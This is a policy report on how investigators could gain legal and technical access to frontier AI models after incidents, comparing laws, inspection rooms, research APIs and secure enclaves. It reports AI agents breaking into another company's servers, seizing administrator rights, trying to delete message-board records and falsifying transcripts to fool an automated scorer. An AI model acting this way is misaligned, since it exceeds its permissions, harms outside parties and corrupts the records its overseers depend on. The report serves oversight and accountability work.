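In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, has the legal powers, but a different body has the expertise in frontier models. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require an online platform or search service to generate new information, including by running a test that Ofcom specifies. Its staff can watch remotely, in real time, how the service's algorithms behave during the test. Ofcom can also appoint an outside specialist to write a report at the company's expense, and it can enter business premises. A company that obstructs it risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

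The power to demand new tests is close to what an incident investigator needs, although the company's own engineers would normally run them. But Ofcom has this power only for its work on illegal content and the protection of children, and only over services that the Online Safety Act covers. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X over sexualised images that people had made with Grok. It could not open one over an AI agent breaking into another company's servers.

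The AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models in depth but has no statutory powers. Developers give it access by agreement and can withhold it. Federal review before release is also voluntary in the United States. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order that asks developers to submit advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

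### The FRONTIER Act's auditors and verifiers

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The larger developers of these models would have to hire outside reviewers, on terms that depend on the developer's size.

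| | Compliance auditor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending |
| Question | Does the developer follow its own published safety plan? | Are the plan and the safeguards good enough? |
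| Timing | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | Materials, records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for the audit | The same for its assessments, with materials unredacted |
| Limits the developer may set | Review on its premises; restrictions on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing material; confidentiality | Reasonable security and confidentiality rules, "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |

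Restrictions on notes may be tolerable for an auditor comparing a company's written policies with its practice, but they would severely impair an investigation that had to analyse transcripts in bulk, as the one at OpenAI did. The verifier's terms are much better. A developer could stop a verifier from keeping its search results only by showing that secrecy required this, and the verifier would have to describe any material limitation in its report.

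The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office promises verifiers access "at any time", but the bill's text requires only timely access on request. A developer could exploit this difference soon after an incident by arguing about what counts as timely.

The access clauses also don't mention weights or training data. The drafters clearly had both in mind, because another section bars states from requiring developers to give outside reviewers "model weights" or "training data". A developer could argue that the drafters would have named them in the access clauses if they had meant to include them. The better reading is that "systems" and "all other information reasonably necessary" include the weights, but Congress could prevent a lawsuit by saying so explicitly.

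A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could order an extra assessment after a serious incident or to check whether earlier findings hold up. The wording may allow the official to send in a verifier that the developer did not choose, which would provide the kind of second look that proved valuable in the Toyota case. The official and the attorney general could also obtain the unredacted report and its supporting materials.

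However, the bill gives the government no power of its own to enter a developer's premises, test a model or issue a subpoena. The government would depend on the verifier, whom the developer normally selects and pays. The verifier is an auditor rather than an investigator, because its job is to judge safeguards. It could still argue that it needs to know why a safeguard failed to judge whether the replacement is adequate.

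A developer that denied a verifier access would face a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Refusing a single request for a year could cost up to $365 million, less than a third of the maximum EU fine for the $40 billion company. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which is likely to worry a rich company more than the fine.

As introduced, the bill would override state laws on audits and incident reports. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would override. Illinois could no longer enforce the yearly audit that SB 315 requires, and no state could give reviewers of catastrophic risk stronger access rights. States would keep their general laws, so subpoenas like Alabama's should still be allowed.

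That version is unlikely to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Trahan had published an outline but no text by late November. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so she would then have to reintroduce hers in a House and Senate that Democrats will control.

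### Bills for an investigation body

Senator Ed Markey's bill, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, comes closest to an NTSB for AI. Like the NTSB, the board would have five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It would have subpoena power but no regulatory role, and would have to publish its findings.

Accounts of the proposed board's remit differ slightly. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* describes reviews of hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds other non-federal systems and near misses. In both accounts, the board would investigate cyber incidents but not problems such as dangerous medical advice. Neither mentions a right to test a model. A board with only subpoena power might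 obtain the weights but still need the developer's help to run them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes a rival plan, the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced on November 18. It would place a board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to find the root causes of significant cyber incidents. The board would not assign blame, which might encourage engineers to talk, and it would have no enforcement authority. Its ability to investigate an uncooperative developer will depend on the strength of the bill's rules on access to information.

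An older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is the clearest about weights. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced it in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Energy would test advanced models before release, and developers would have to supply code, training data, weights and architecture details on request. The programme is for testing new models, but a department that already had the weights and people who could run them would be well placed to investigate an incident.

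Other Senate work is less advanced. A draft from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would have the commerce secretary set up an AI Risk Board. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, planned to revive an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz but had not introduced it by mid-September (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

Anthropic has also written a bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The early draft is private, so outsiders cannot compare its access terms with those of the FRONTIER Act.

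Congress could also investigate incidents itself. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported in September that House Democrats were preparing for a possible select committee on AI with subpoena power. Lau, Frame and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea because they want to protect their jurisdictions. A new caucus of House members plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen, but as an informal group it cannot compel anyone to answer.

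### An unreleased model that harms outsiders

No law now in force clearly gives an outside inspector access to the weights of an unreleased model that a company uses only on its own premises, even if the model harms people outside. A similar case occurred at Hugging Face, where most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model.

| Law or bill | Does it apply? | Does it give access to the weights? |
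|---|---|---|
| NTSB statute | No, unless the model was involved in a transport accident | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Doubtful for the unreleased model | Probably by remote testing, if it applies |
| UK Online Safety Act | No, because the model is not part of a covered online service | No |
| California, New York and Illinois reporting rules | Arguably not | No |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Probably | Probably, through a verifier |
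| Markey's board | If the victim's systems fall within its remit | Possibly, by subpoena |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Probably, if the cyber incident is significant enough | Unclear |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Probably, if the model is large enough | Yes |

The state laws are less useful than they first appear because their definitions are narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

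Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face case might satisfy the parts about deception and testing but would be harder to fit to the part about catastrophic risk. They wrote in July, before investigators found that some of the agents had altered their own records. That finding makes deception easier to argue but does little to prove a risk of mass casualties. Even when an incident must be reported, the report requires little more than a date and a short summary, so Arnold and Llerena also want authorities to have investigative powers.

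The EU faces a difficulty because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The exemption might not apply if a company used an unreleased model in its daily work. The Act's preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's products may well fall outside that exclusion.

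Some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. If OpenAI offers Sol in the EU, the Commission's AI Office could also evaluate it and investigate why it took part in the attack. The findings might not apply to the research model, but they would provide more information than any European authority could get by asking about the research model alone.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this case better than the state laws. Verifiers would have to consider catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and the developer would have to report "loss of control" within 72 hours as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. The bill does not define loss of control, so a company could argue that agents that stopped when it switched them off had never escaped its control. That argument would be weak for the Hugging Face agents, since OpenAI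 took at least a week to realise that they were its own.

By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill about shutting models down, would not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast reports that sponsors introduced the bill in response to the break-in, but that it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

### Inspection without a warrant

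An American inspection law would also have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. The leading case on workplace inspections is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). A federal safety inspector asked to look around the working area of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The owner, Bill Barlow, turned the inspector away because he had no warrant.

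The Supreme Court held a statute unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed such inspections without a warrant. An agency could get a warrant by showing either that it had chosen the business under a neutral general plan or that it had specific evidence of a violation. It did not need evidence of a crime, which a police search would require.

Closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect frequent inspection, are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a vehicle dismantling yard, the Court set three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest, the inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

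AI developers probably do not count as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle junkyards. It refused to add hotels, even though they needed licences and had to keep guest registers. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers register with the government, but registration alone seems unlikely to be enough. Transport companies have a much longer history of close regulation, so the NTSB's right of entry might not survive a constitutional challenge if Congress copied it into an AI law.

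*Patel* also established that, outside such industries, a business must normally have a chance to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing an inspection. In that case, Los Angeles hotel owners could be arrested on the spot for refusing to show police their registers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could refuse a verifier, and the attorney general would then have to go to court. That is safer constitutionally, although the developer might complain that a fine of $1 million a day makes objecting too expensive. It is also unsettled whether the Fourth Amendment would apply to the verifier at all, because it restricts the government and those acting for it, and the verifier is a private body that the developer hires.

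Users may have their own rights in the records. Lau, Frame and Lennett report that in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Supreme Court ruled that police carried out a search when they made Google hand over phone location data. If courts extend that reasoning to chatbot conversations, an inspector might need a warrant to read users' chats even when the developer consents.

Congress could still write a strong inspection power. A serious incident would supply much of the specific evidence a judge would want before issuing a warrant. The Court in *Barlow's* also accepted that agencies could seek warrants without first notifying the business, so an inspector would not have to give a developer time to alter its records.

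## Inspection rooms, structured API access and secure enclaves

A legal right to test a model leaves open where the test will run, who can watch it, and what the investigator can take away. In an inspection room, the investigator works on the developer's machines at its premises and leaves the material there. With structured access, the investigator works remotely through an interface that permits chosen operations and keeps the weights on the developer's servers. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated computing environment that shields its contents even from the machine's operator, so a developer and an investigator can combine secret material without showing it to each other.

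### An experiment on the fine-tuning data

The health chatbot that recommended ten times the safe dose makes a useful test of all three. Suppose the developer fine-tuned it on 50,000 example conversations, and the investigator suspects that 120 of them contain a misplaced decimal point. The investigator wants to return to the checkpoint saved just before fine-tuning and repeat the process in three versions:

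- with all 50,000 examples, to confirm that this reproduces the error
- without the 120 suspect examples
- without 120 other examples, picked at random, in case the error disappears no matter which examples are missing

If the suspect examples caused the error, only the models trained without them should give the safe dose. If those models still get it wrong, something else may have caused the error, or the investigator's search may have missed other examples containing the same mistake. Chance also affects training, so the investigator would train each version three times and ask all nine models the same 500 questions about doses.

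The computing bill would be small. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. With a trillion weights and 1,000 tokens per example, one run takes

6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^7) = 3 × 10^20 operations

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. One run would therefore take about 210 chip-hours and cost several hundred dollars at rental prices. All nine would cost about $5,000.

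Memory is a bigger obstacle. Full fine-tuning usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the software stores gradients and optimizer values alongside the weights. A model with a trillion weights would need about 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s. LoRA, a method that needs less memory, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. But if the developer used full fine-tuning and the investigator used LoRA, a different result might come from the change of method rather than the data.

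### Inspection rooms

The rooms that courts ordered for OpenAI's training data were designed for reading and searching. The dose experiment also requires training, so the machine in the room needs a connection to some of the developer's AI chips, though not to the internet. A visit might go like this:

1. The developer copies the checkpoint, the fine-tuning data and the training code to an isolated part of its computer cluster.
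2. The investigator works on the developer's machine while a supervisor is present, under entry rules like those in the OpenAI lawsuits.
3. The investigator searches the data for the drug's name, reads the results and marks the 120 suspect examples.
4. An engineer helps to start the nine training runs, and the investigator returns to question the finished models.
5. A reviewer checks the investigator's notes and results for confidential material before they leave the building.

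The main advantage is flexibility. If the 120 examples turn out to be harmless, the investigator can look through the rest of the data, ask the engineer what else changed that week and start a different experiment the same afternoon.

The results that need to leave the room are tiny. For each of the nine models, the investigator needs the number of dangerous answers out of 500. Nine such counts can carry at most 9 × log₂(501) ≈ 81 bits, about as much as ten letters of text. Smuggling out two terabytes of weights in this form would take about 200 billion reports. The developer therefore has little reason to object to exporting the counts, though it may reasonably want tighter rules for the text of the 120 examples.

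Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible at the time. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic shows that it is now feasible for a small team at a willing company. But even that agreement excludes the model's architecture, which the code for a fine-tuning run would normally reveal. METR might therefore have to let an Anthropic engineer run the dose experiment and accept the engineer's description of what the code did.

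Brundage and colleagues suggest showing such material on site to only part of the outside team, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. That seems sensible. They also suggest having an AI summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. This is riskier, because an investigator who received only the summary would have nothing to check it against. The investigators at OpenAI could catch GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes because they had the transcripts.

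If the developer employs both the inspection room's supervisor and the person who reviews the investigators' notes, it can follow the investigation almost line by line. A neutral supervisor, paid from a common fund or appointed by a court, would cost little compared with the rest of the work.

### Structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane described how developers could let outsiders use a model without publishing its weights, and so keep control of what they could do with it. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied this idea to outside research in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They found that commercial APIs did not meet many researchers' needs and proposed research APIs with deeper access.

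With a good research API, the investigator could run the dose experiment without visiting the developer:

1. The developer publishes a list of permitted operations and a mock version of the system, such as a small public model and a few invented conversations.
2. The investigator writes the experiment and fixes its bugs using the mock version.
3. The investigator submits the job, which names the checkpoint, the rule for removing examples and the questions to ask.
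4. Software, or an employee, checks that the job uses only permitted operations.
5. The developer's servers run it and send back the answers.

To show that wrong doses in the training data caused the error, the investigator needs the earlier checkpoint and the developer's own data. An ordinary commercial fine-tuning service is not enough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure cloud. With such a service, the investigator could upload 120 wrong doses and show that they corrupt the finished model, but this would prove only that such data can cause the error.

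An interface can also give useful answers without exposing much of the model. Suppose the investigator wants to know which of the 50,000 examples pushed the model towards the dangerous answer. Let *L*(*z*) be the model's loss on an example *z*, a number that is higher when the model finds the example less likely. A small training step on *z* moves the weights by −η∇*L*(*z*), where ∇*L* is the gradient and η is the step size. The loss on the dangerous answer *d* then changes by approximately

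−η ∇*L*(*z*) · ∇*L*(*d*)

If the product of the two gradients is large and positive, training on *z* made the dangerous answer more likely. Each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so downloading all 50,000 would be impractical and would reveal a lot about the model. The interface could instead compute the products on the developer's servers and return one number per example. The investigator would then read the highest-scoring examples first. Because the formula only approximates the effect of a single training step, the investigator would confirm any suspicion by retraining.

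Developers have good reason to limit access to raw internal signals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used these signals to recover parts of a model, and in some cases its weights. They add that APIs and on-site work reduce this risk. For most investigations a score or an error rate is enough, so an interface could return those by default and require extra approval for raw activations and gradients.

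The approach has worked on a simpler system. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 project with the French video platform Dailymotion. The project used software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying data without seeing them. Outside researchers wrote code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on the real records on its own server. The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the underlying data, the project avoided a lengthy legal review.

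None of the leading closed developers appears to offer outsiders a standing interface like the one in the dose experiment. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe access to a model's internals, and even to its written reasoning, as heavily restricted. An investigator would therefore probably have to wait for the developer to build such an interface while its engineers were busy with the incident.

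### How a secure enclave works

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit. A computer has to decrypt the data to compute on it, and whoever runs the machine can then usually read it. An enclave also encrypts the data in the computer's memory.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how secure enclaves work. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements that anyone can check against the manufacturer's public certificates. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops.

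The signed statements provide evidence, called attestation, of what code is running inside the enclave. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip then signs all the hashes. A user sends a random number and checks that it appears in the signed report, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The user also needs to know which software the hashes stand for. Ideally, the source code is public, so anyone can rebuild the software and get the same hashes.

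With an enclave, the dose experiment would work as follows:

1. One side rents a machine with suitable chips and starts the agreed software. This side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. Both sides check the attestation.
3. The developer uploads the checkpoint, the fine-tuning data and the training code. The investigator uploads the 500 questions and the search terms that pick out the suspect examples.
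4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the experiment.
5. The enclave trains and questions the nine models, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

Code review is awkward when the code itself is secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts. Software in the enclave then confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. An investigator can also avoid much of the problem by writing general code that removes whatever matches a private list. The developer reads the code but never sees the list, which holds the sensitive details, such as a drug's name.

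An enclave still requires trust. Its guarantees can fail if the cloud company and the chip maker collude, or if the approved software has a flaw. Some of the lowest-level software is closed-source, so users have to trust Intel or AMD. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclave hardware. Some can only be exploited with physical access, so it is safer to rent the machine from a cloud company that neither the developer nor the investigators control. Attestation verifies which software is running, but not whether the developer uploaded the right checkpoint and data.

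Developers may eventually have enclaves that they built for purposes other than investigations. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running AI models in enclaves to serve users. It covers AI chips with built-in enclave support and a design that connects a protected CPU (the computer's main processor) to a separate AI chip. A company that already served its models this way could set up an enclave for an investigator much more easily.

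### What the enclave pilots ran

The first pilot on Nvidia's H100 enclaves took place in 2024, with Anthropic as the model's owner and the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) as the evaluator. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used GPT-2 in place of a secret Anthropic model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of a secret test. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, and its largest version has about 1.5 billion weights.

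The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The evaluator could see GPT-2's architecture, and Beers and Toner note that Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions.

Beers and Toner argued prematurely, based on the early pilots, that AI companies could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. An exercise with a public model and five public questions could show that the procedure worked, but not that a company would trust it with a valuable model. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined acknowledges that the 2024 pilot fell short of the main goal because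 neither side had a real secret to protect.

Both sides had real secrets in the 2026 pilots, which Google DeepMind announced in August. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models from 2025, with unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100 GPU.

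*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google could not see the test prompts. The technical report, by Trask, Messing and colleagues, is more cautious. It says that removing Google's proprietary code from the model's software would have been too much work, so the evaluators could not inspect all of that software. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the operating system builds, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

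Google was therefore the model's owner, the cloud company and the verifier. The usual argument for an enclave is that a cloud company would need the chip maker's help to cheat, but that argument is weaker when the evaluators cannot inspect all the code the cloud company supplies. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, and the arrangement was probably good enough for a benchmark. An investigator who suspected Google of hiding something should ask for a different cloud company and an independent verifier.

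In the 2026 pilots, the evaluators also had only black-box access. The pilots show that an investigator could put 500 secret questions to a finished commercial model, but the dose experiment also requires nine training runs.

Tests on open-weight models have gone further. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1 in an enclave across eight Nvidia H200 chips. The model has about 744 billion weights. Pour Demain read its activations with an interpretability tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. This was white-box work at close to frontier scale, but anyone could download the model's weights, so nobody had to trust the enclave to keep them secret.

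*Attestable Audits* (2025) focuses on proving results to outsiders. Its prototype ran standard safety tests on the open-weight model Llama 3.1 in an Amazon enclave and produced signed results that others could check. It deliberately used a basic type of enclave that many systems could match. The paper noted that enclaves for AI chips could not yet spread a model over several chips. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes newer chips that ease this limit, Nvidia's Blackwell B300s, which a cloud company can divide into protected groups of one, two, four or eight.

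### The cost in speed

Trask, Messing and colleagues put the slowdown from enclaves at less than 5%, but that figure is Nvidia's, from 2023, and they did not test it themselves. More recent measurements vary widely. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that enclaves reduced the output of language models by about 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with standard software. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) found that delays between tokens rose by anywhere from about 1% to more than 100%. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs AI models in enclaves for customers, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

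The slowdown varies because calculations inside an AI chip run at full speed in an enclave, but every exchange between the chip and the CPU has to pass through an encrypted staging area. Software that makes many small exchanges slows down a lot. Handling many requests at once reduces the overhead per request, which helps an investigator with 4,500 questions to ask (500 for each of nine models) more than one holding a single long conversation.

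Verma and Drean measured an 18–32% loss in training throughput on models with 31 billion and 70 billion weights. At those rates, a set of fine-tuning runs that normally takes ten hours would take 12 to 15 hours.

Reading activations in an enclave is slower, mostly because of the interpretability tool. In one comparison by McCann-Sayles and Verma, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an enclave. The tool prevents the chip from replaying a recorded sequence of instructions, so the CPU has to send them one at a time, and the enclave slows each of those exchanges. The delay is acceptable for an investigator who needs a few thousand readings.

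Scale is still a problem for full fine-tuning. A machine with eight B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, so the dose experiment, which needs 16 terabytes, would require at least seven of these machines working together. Trask, Messing and colleagues leave such clusters to future work. LoRA could reduce the requirement to one or two machines. Verma and Drean mention a project that fine-tuned Kimi K2-Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, in enclaves on older chips, presumably with a memory-saving method.

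The remaining obstacles are therefore mostly engineering and paperwork. Trask, Messing and colleagues now regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. The 28 minutes it took to approve a five-question test were an early sign of this.

### Choosing between them

Apart from the timing of the 2024 pilot, the set-up times in this table are rough estimates.

| | Inspection room | Structured access | Secure enclave |
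|---|---|---|---|
| Operations possible | Almost anything the developer's systems can do, including data searches and retraining | Whatever the interface permits, which can include activations, gradients and fine-tuning | In principle, anything both sides approve; on closed models, only queries so far |
| Who sees the investigator's queries | The developer, unless the rules prevent monitoring | The developer, whose servers process them | Only the investigator, if the enclave works; the developer still sees any code that isn't blacked out |
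| What can leave | Notes and results that pass a review | The outputs of permitted operations | The results both sides agreed to release |
| Set-up time | Days to weeks | Months to build, then hours for each job | 28 minutes for GPT-2 and five questions; probably months for fine-tuning a frontier model |
| Trust in the developer | High, because it runs the machines and supplies the material | High, because the investigator cannot see what the servers actually ran | Lower for secrecy and for which code ran, but the developer still supplies the model and data |

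An inspection room is currently the best choice for the dose experiment. It is the only one of the three options that a cooperative developer could set up within weeks for full fine-tuning of a large closed model. It also suits an investigator who does not yet know the cause and will need to change plans often. A research API would make more sense for a regulator that expects to investigate the same developer repeatedly, because the cost of building it would be spread over many cases.

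Investigators can also combine these arrangements. An investigator could find the suspect examples and train the nine models in an inspection room, then have the developer load the finished models into an enclave for the 500 questions. The developer would know which data the investigator suspected, but not how the investigator planned to test the models.

### When the developer can watch the questions

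A developer that sees an investigator search for one drug's name can guess what the investigator suspects. Its lawyers can prepare employees for interviews on that subject and look for a more convenient explanation. A dishonest developer could alter records the investigator has not yet requested, or change the model behind the interface so that it answers the next questions safely.

Questions can also leak without bad intent. If the 500 questions end up in the company's logs and then in its training data, a later model may learn the right answers without becoming safer in general. Retesting the model after a repair would then reveal little about its general safety. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leakage for roughly half of 31 models.

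The investigators at OpenAI in August 2026 had little protection of this kind because their analysis agents ran on OpenAI's own model, which probably gave the company the technical ability to see their queries. Nothing indicates that OpenAI used this ability to interfere, but an agreement for the next investigation should state who can read logs of the investigators' queries, and when.

Developers have fair reasons to want some monitoring, since a visitor might try to copy the weights or look up a particular customer's conversations. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that a developer may need to keep weights private even from most of its own organisation, so it is unlikely to leave an outsider unmonitored. The paper also argues that the evaluator's secrets need protection.

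Secrecy can also keep investigators from learning things the company could tell them. At OpenAI, the investigators got their much larger set of transcripts because they told the company about the gaps they had found. An engineer who knows which drug is at issue might remember that a contractor supplied those examples in a hurry. The investigator should therefore be free to share a line of inquiry, but the access arrangement should not reveal it automatically.

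Two inexpensive measures would help keep investigators' queries from the developer during an investigation. Software can detect forbidden actions, such as large downloads, and alert the developer only when one occurs. A neutral third party can hold the full query log and release it when the investigation ends, so the developer can still check the work and challenge mistakes. A precedent is the work-product doctrine, which normally lets each side in a lawsuit keep its preparation from the other.

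An investigator can also hide the real question among others. Searching the data for 50 drugs takes little more effort than searching for one, and it leaves the developer unsure which drug matters. This works less well for training experiments, because testing 50 drugs separately would take hundreds of training runs instead of nine.

An enclave gives stronger protection, but only if the developer agrees to the experiment. Beers and Toner point out that in OpenMined's early deployments the model's owner could approve or reject every research question, and they suggest legislation for cases where an owner refuses important research. Such a law, or a well-drafted contract, could require the developer to approve types of operation instead of each question. For example, the developer might have to let the investigator repeat fine-tuning, leaving out any examples the investigator chooses, and the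 choice could stay secret inside the enclave.

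## Preserving the evidence and proving it is the right model and data

Inspection rooms, research interfaces and enclaves all let an investigator run experiments on whatever the developer supplies. Suppose the developer of the health chatbot corrected the dosage error in a routine update and then supplied the updated weights by mistake. Every run would give the safe dose, and the investigator might conclude that the weights had never caused the error.

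Access is therefore reliable only if the evidence also meets three conditions. It must be preserved, so that it still exists when someone asks for it. It must be authentic, meaning that it is what the developer says it is, such as the model that served a particular user or the data used to train that model. It must also be complete, with nothing relevant missing.

### How evidence disappears

Much evidence is lost through ordinary housekeeping, as developers update models, delete old checkpoints to free storage and let logs expire. OpenAI (2025) told a court that it purges a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it, and that it normally keeps API records for 30 days. If the health chatbot ran on that API, OpenAI might no longer have the conversation when an investigator arrived five weeks after the dangerous dose.

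Developers also delete training data. Before the copyright lawsuits began, OpenAI deleted two datasets, Books1 and Books2. *Privilege Preserved*, by the law firm Sterne Kessler, describes them as made from pirated books. OpenAI gave "non-use" as the reason for the deletion but later claimed that its reasons were privileged, and the district judge ruled in its favour (Stein, 2026). According to eDiscovery Today's *Order is “Clearly Erroneous”* (2026), OpenAI eventually produced the versions it could recover. Without a record made before the deletion, outsiders can't easily check whether the recovered versions match the originals.

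Emergency repairs can also destroy evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, the company took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and preserved its storage before bringing a rebuilt system into service. After a further alert on July 19, staff wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and started to rebuild the surrounding cluster, database and storage. Stopping an intrusion often requires such repairs, but someone has to copy the machines first, because reinstalling them can erase their local logs.

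OpenAI kept the research model behind most of the attack and said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it (OpenAI, 2026). The company moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the other available copies. It had reported that the whole model family was shut down by July 23, but found another checkpoint in use and shut it down on July 29. A developer without a full inventory of its checkpoints can't be sure it has preserved them all.

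OpenAI copied the agents' message board on July 20, a week after the period under investigation ended. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. They think significant changes are unlikely but could not rule them out, because they had no transcripts from July 19.

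An investigator's own work also needs protection. Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024) reports that OpenAI and the newspapers disagreed over whether OpenAI engineers had deleted the newspapers' search results in November 2024 or only reformatted them in a way that allowed the newspapers to repeat their searches.

### Transcripts that agents had altered

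At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident (about 7%) contained falsified records. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of falsification, so the falsified records probably had little effect on their conclusions.

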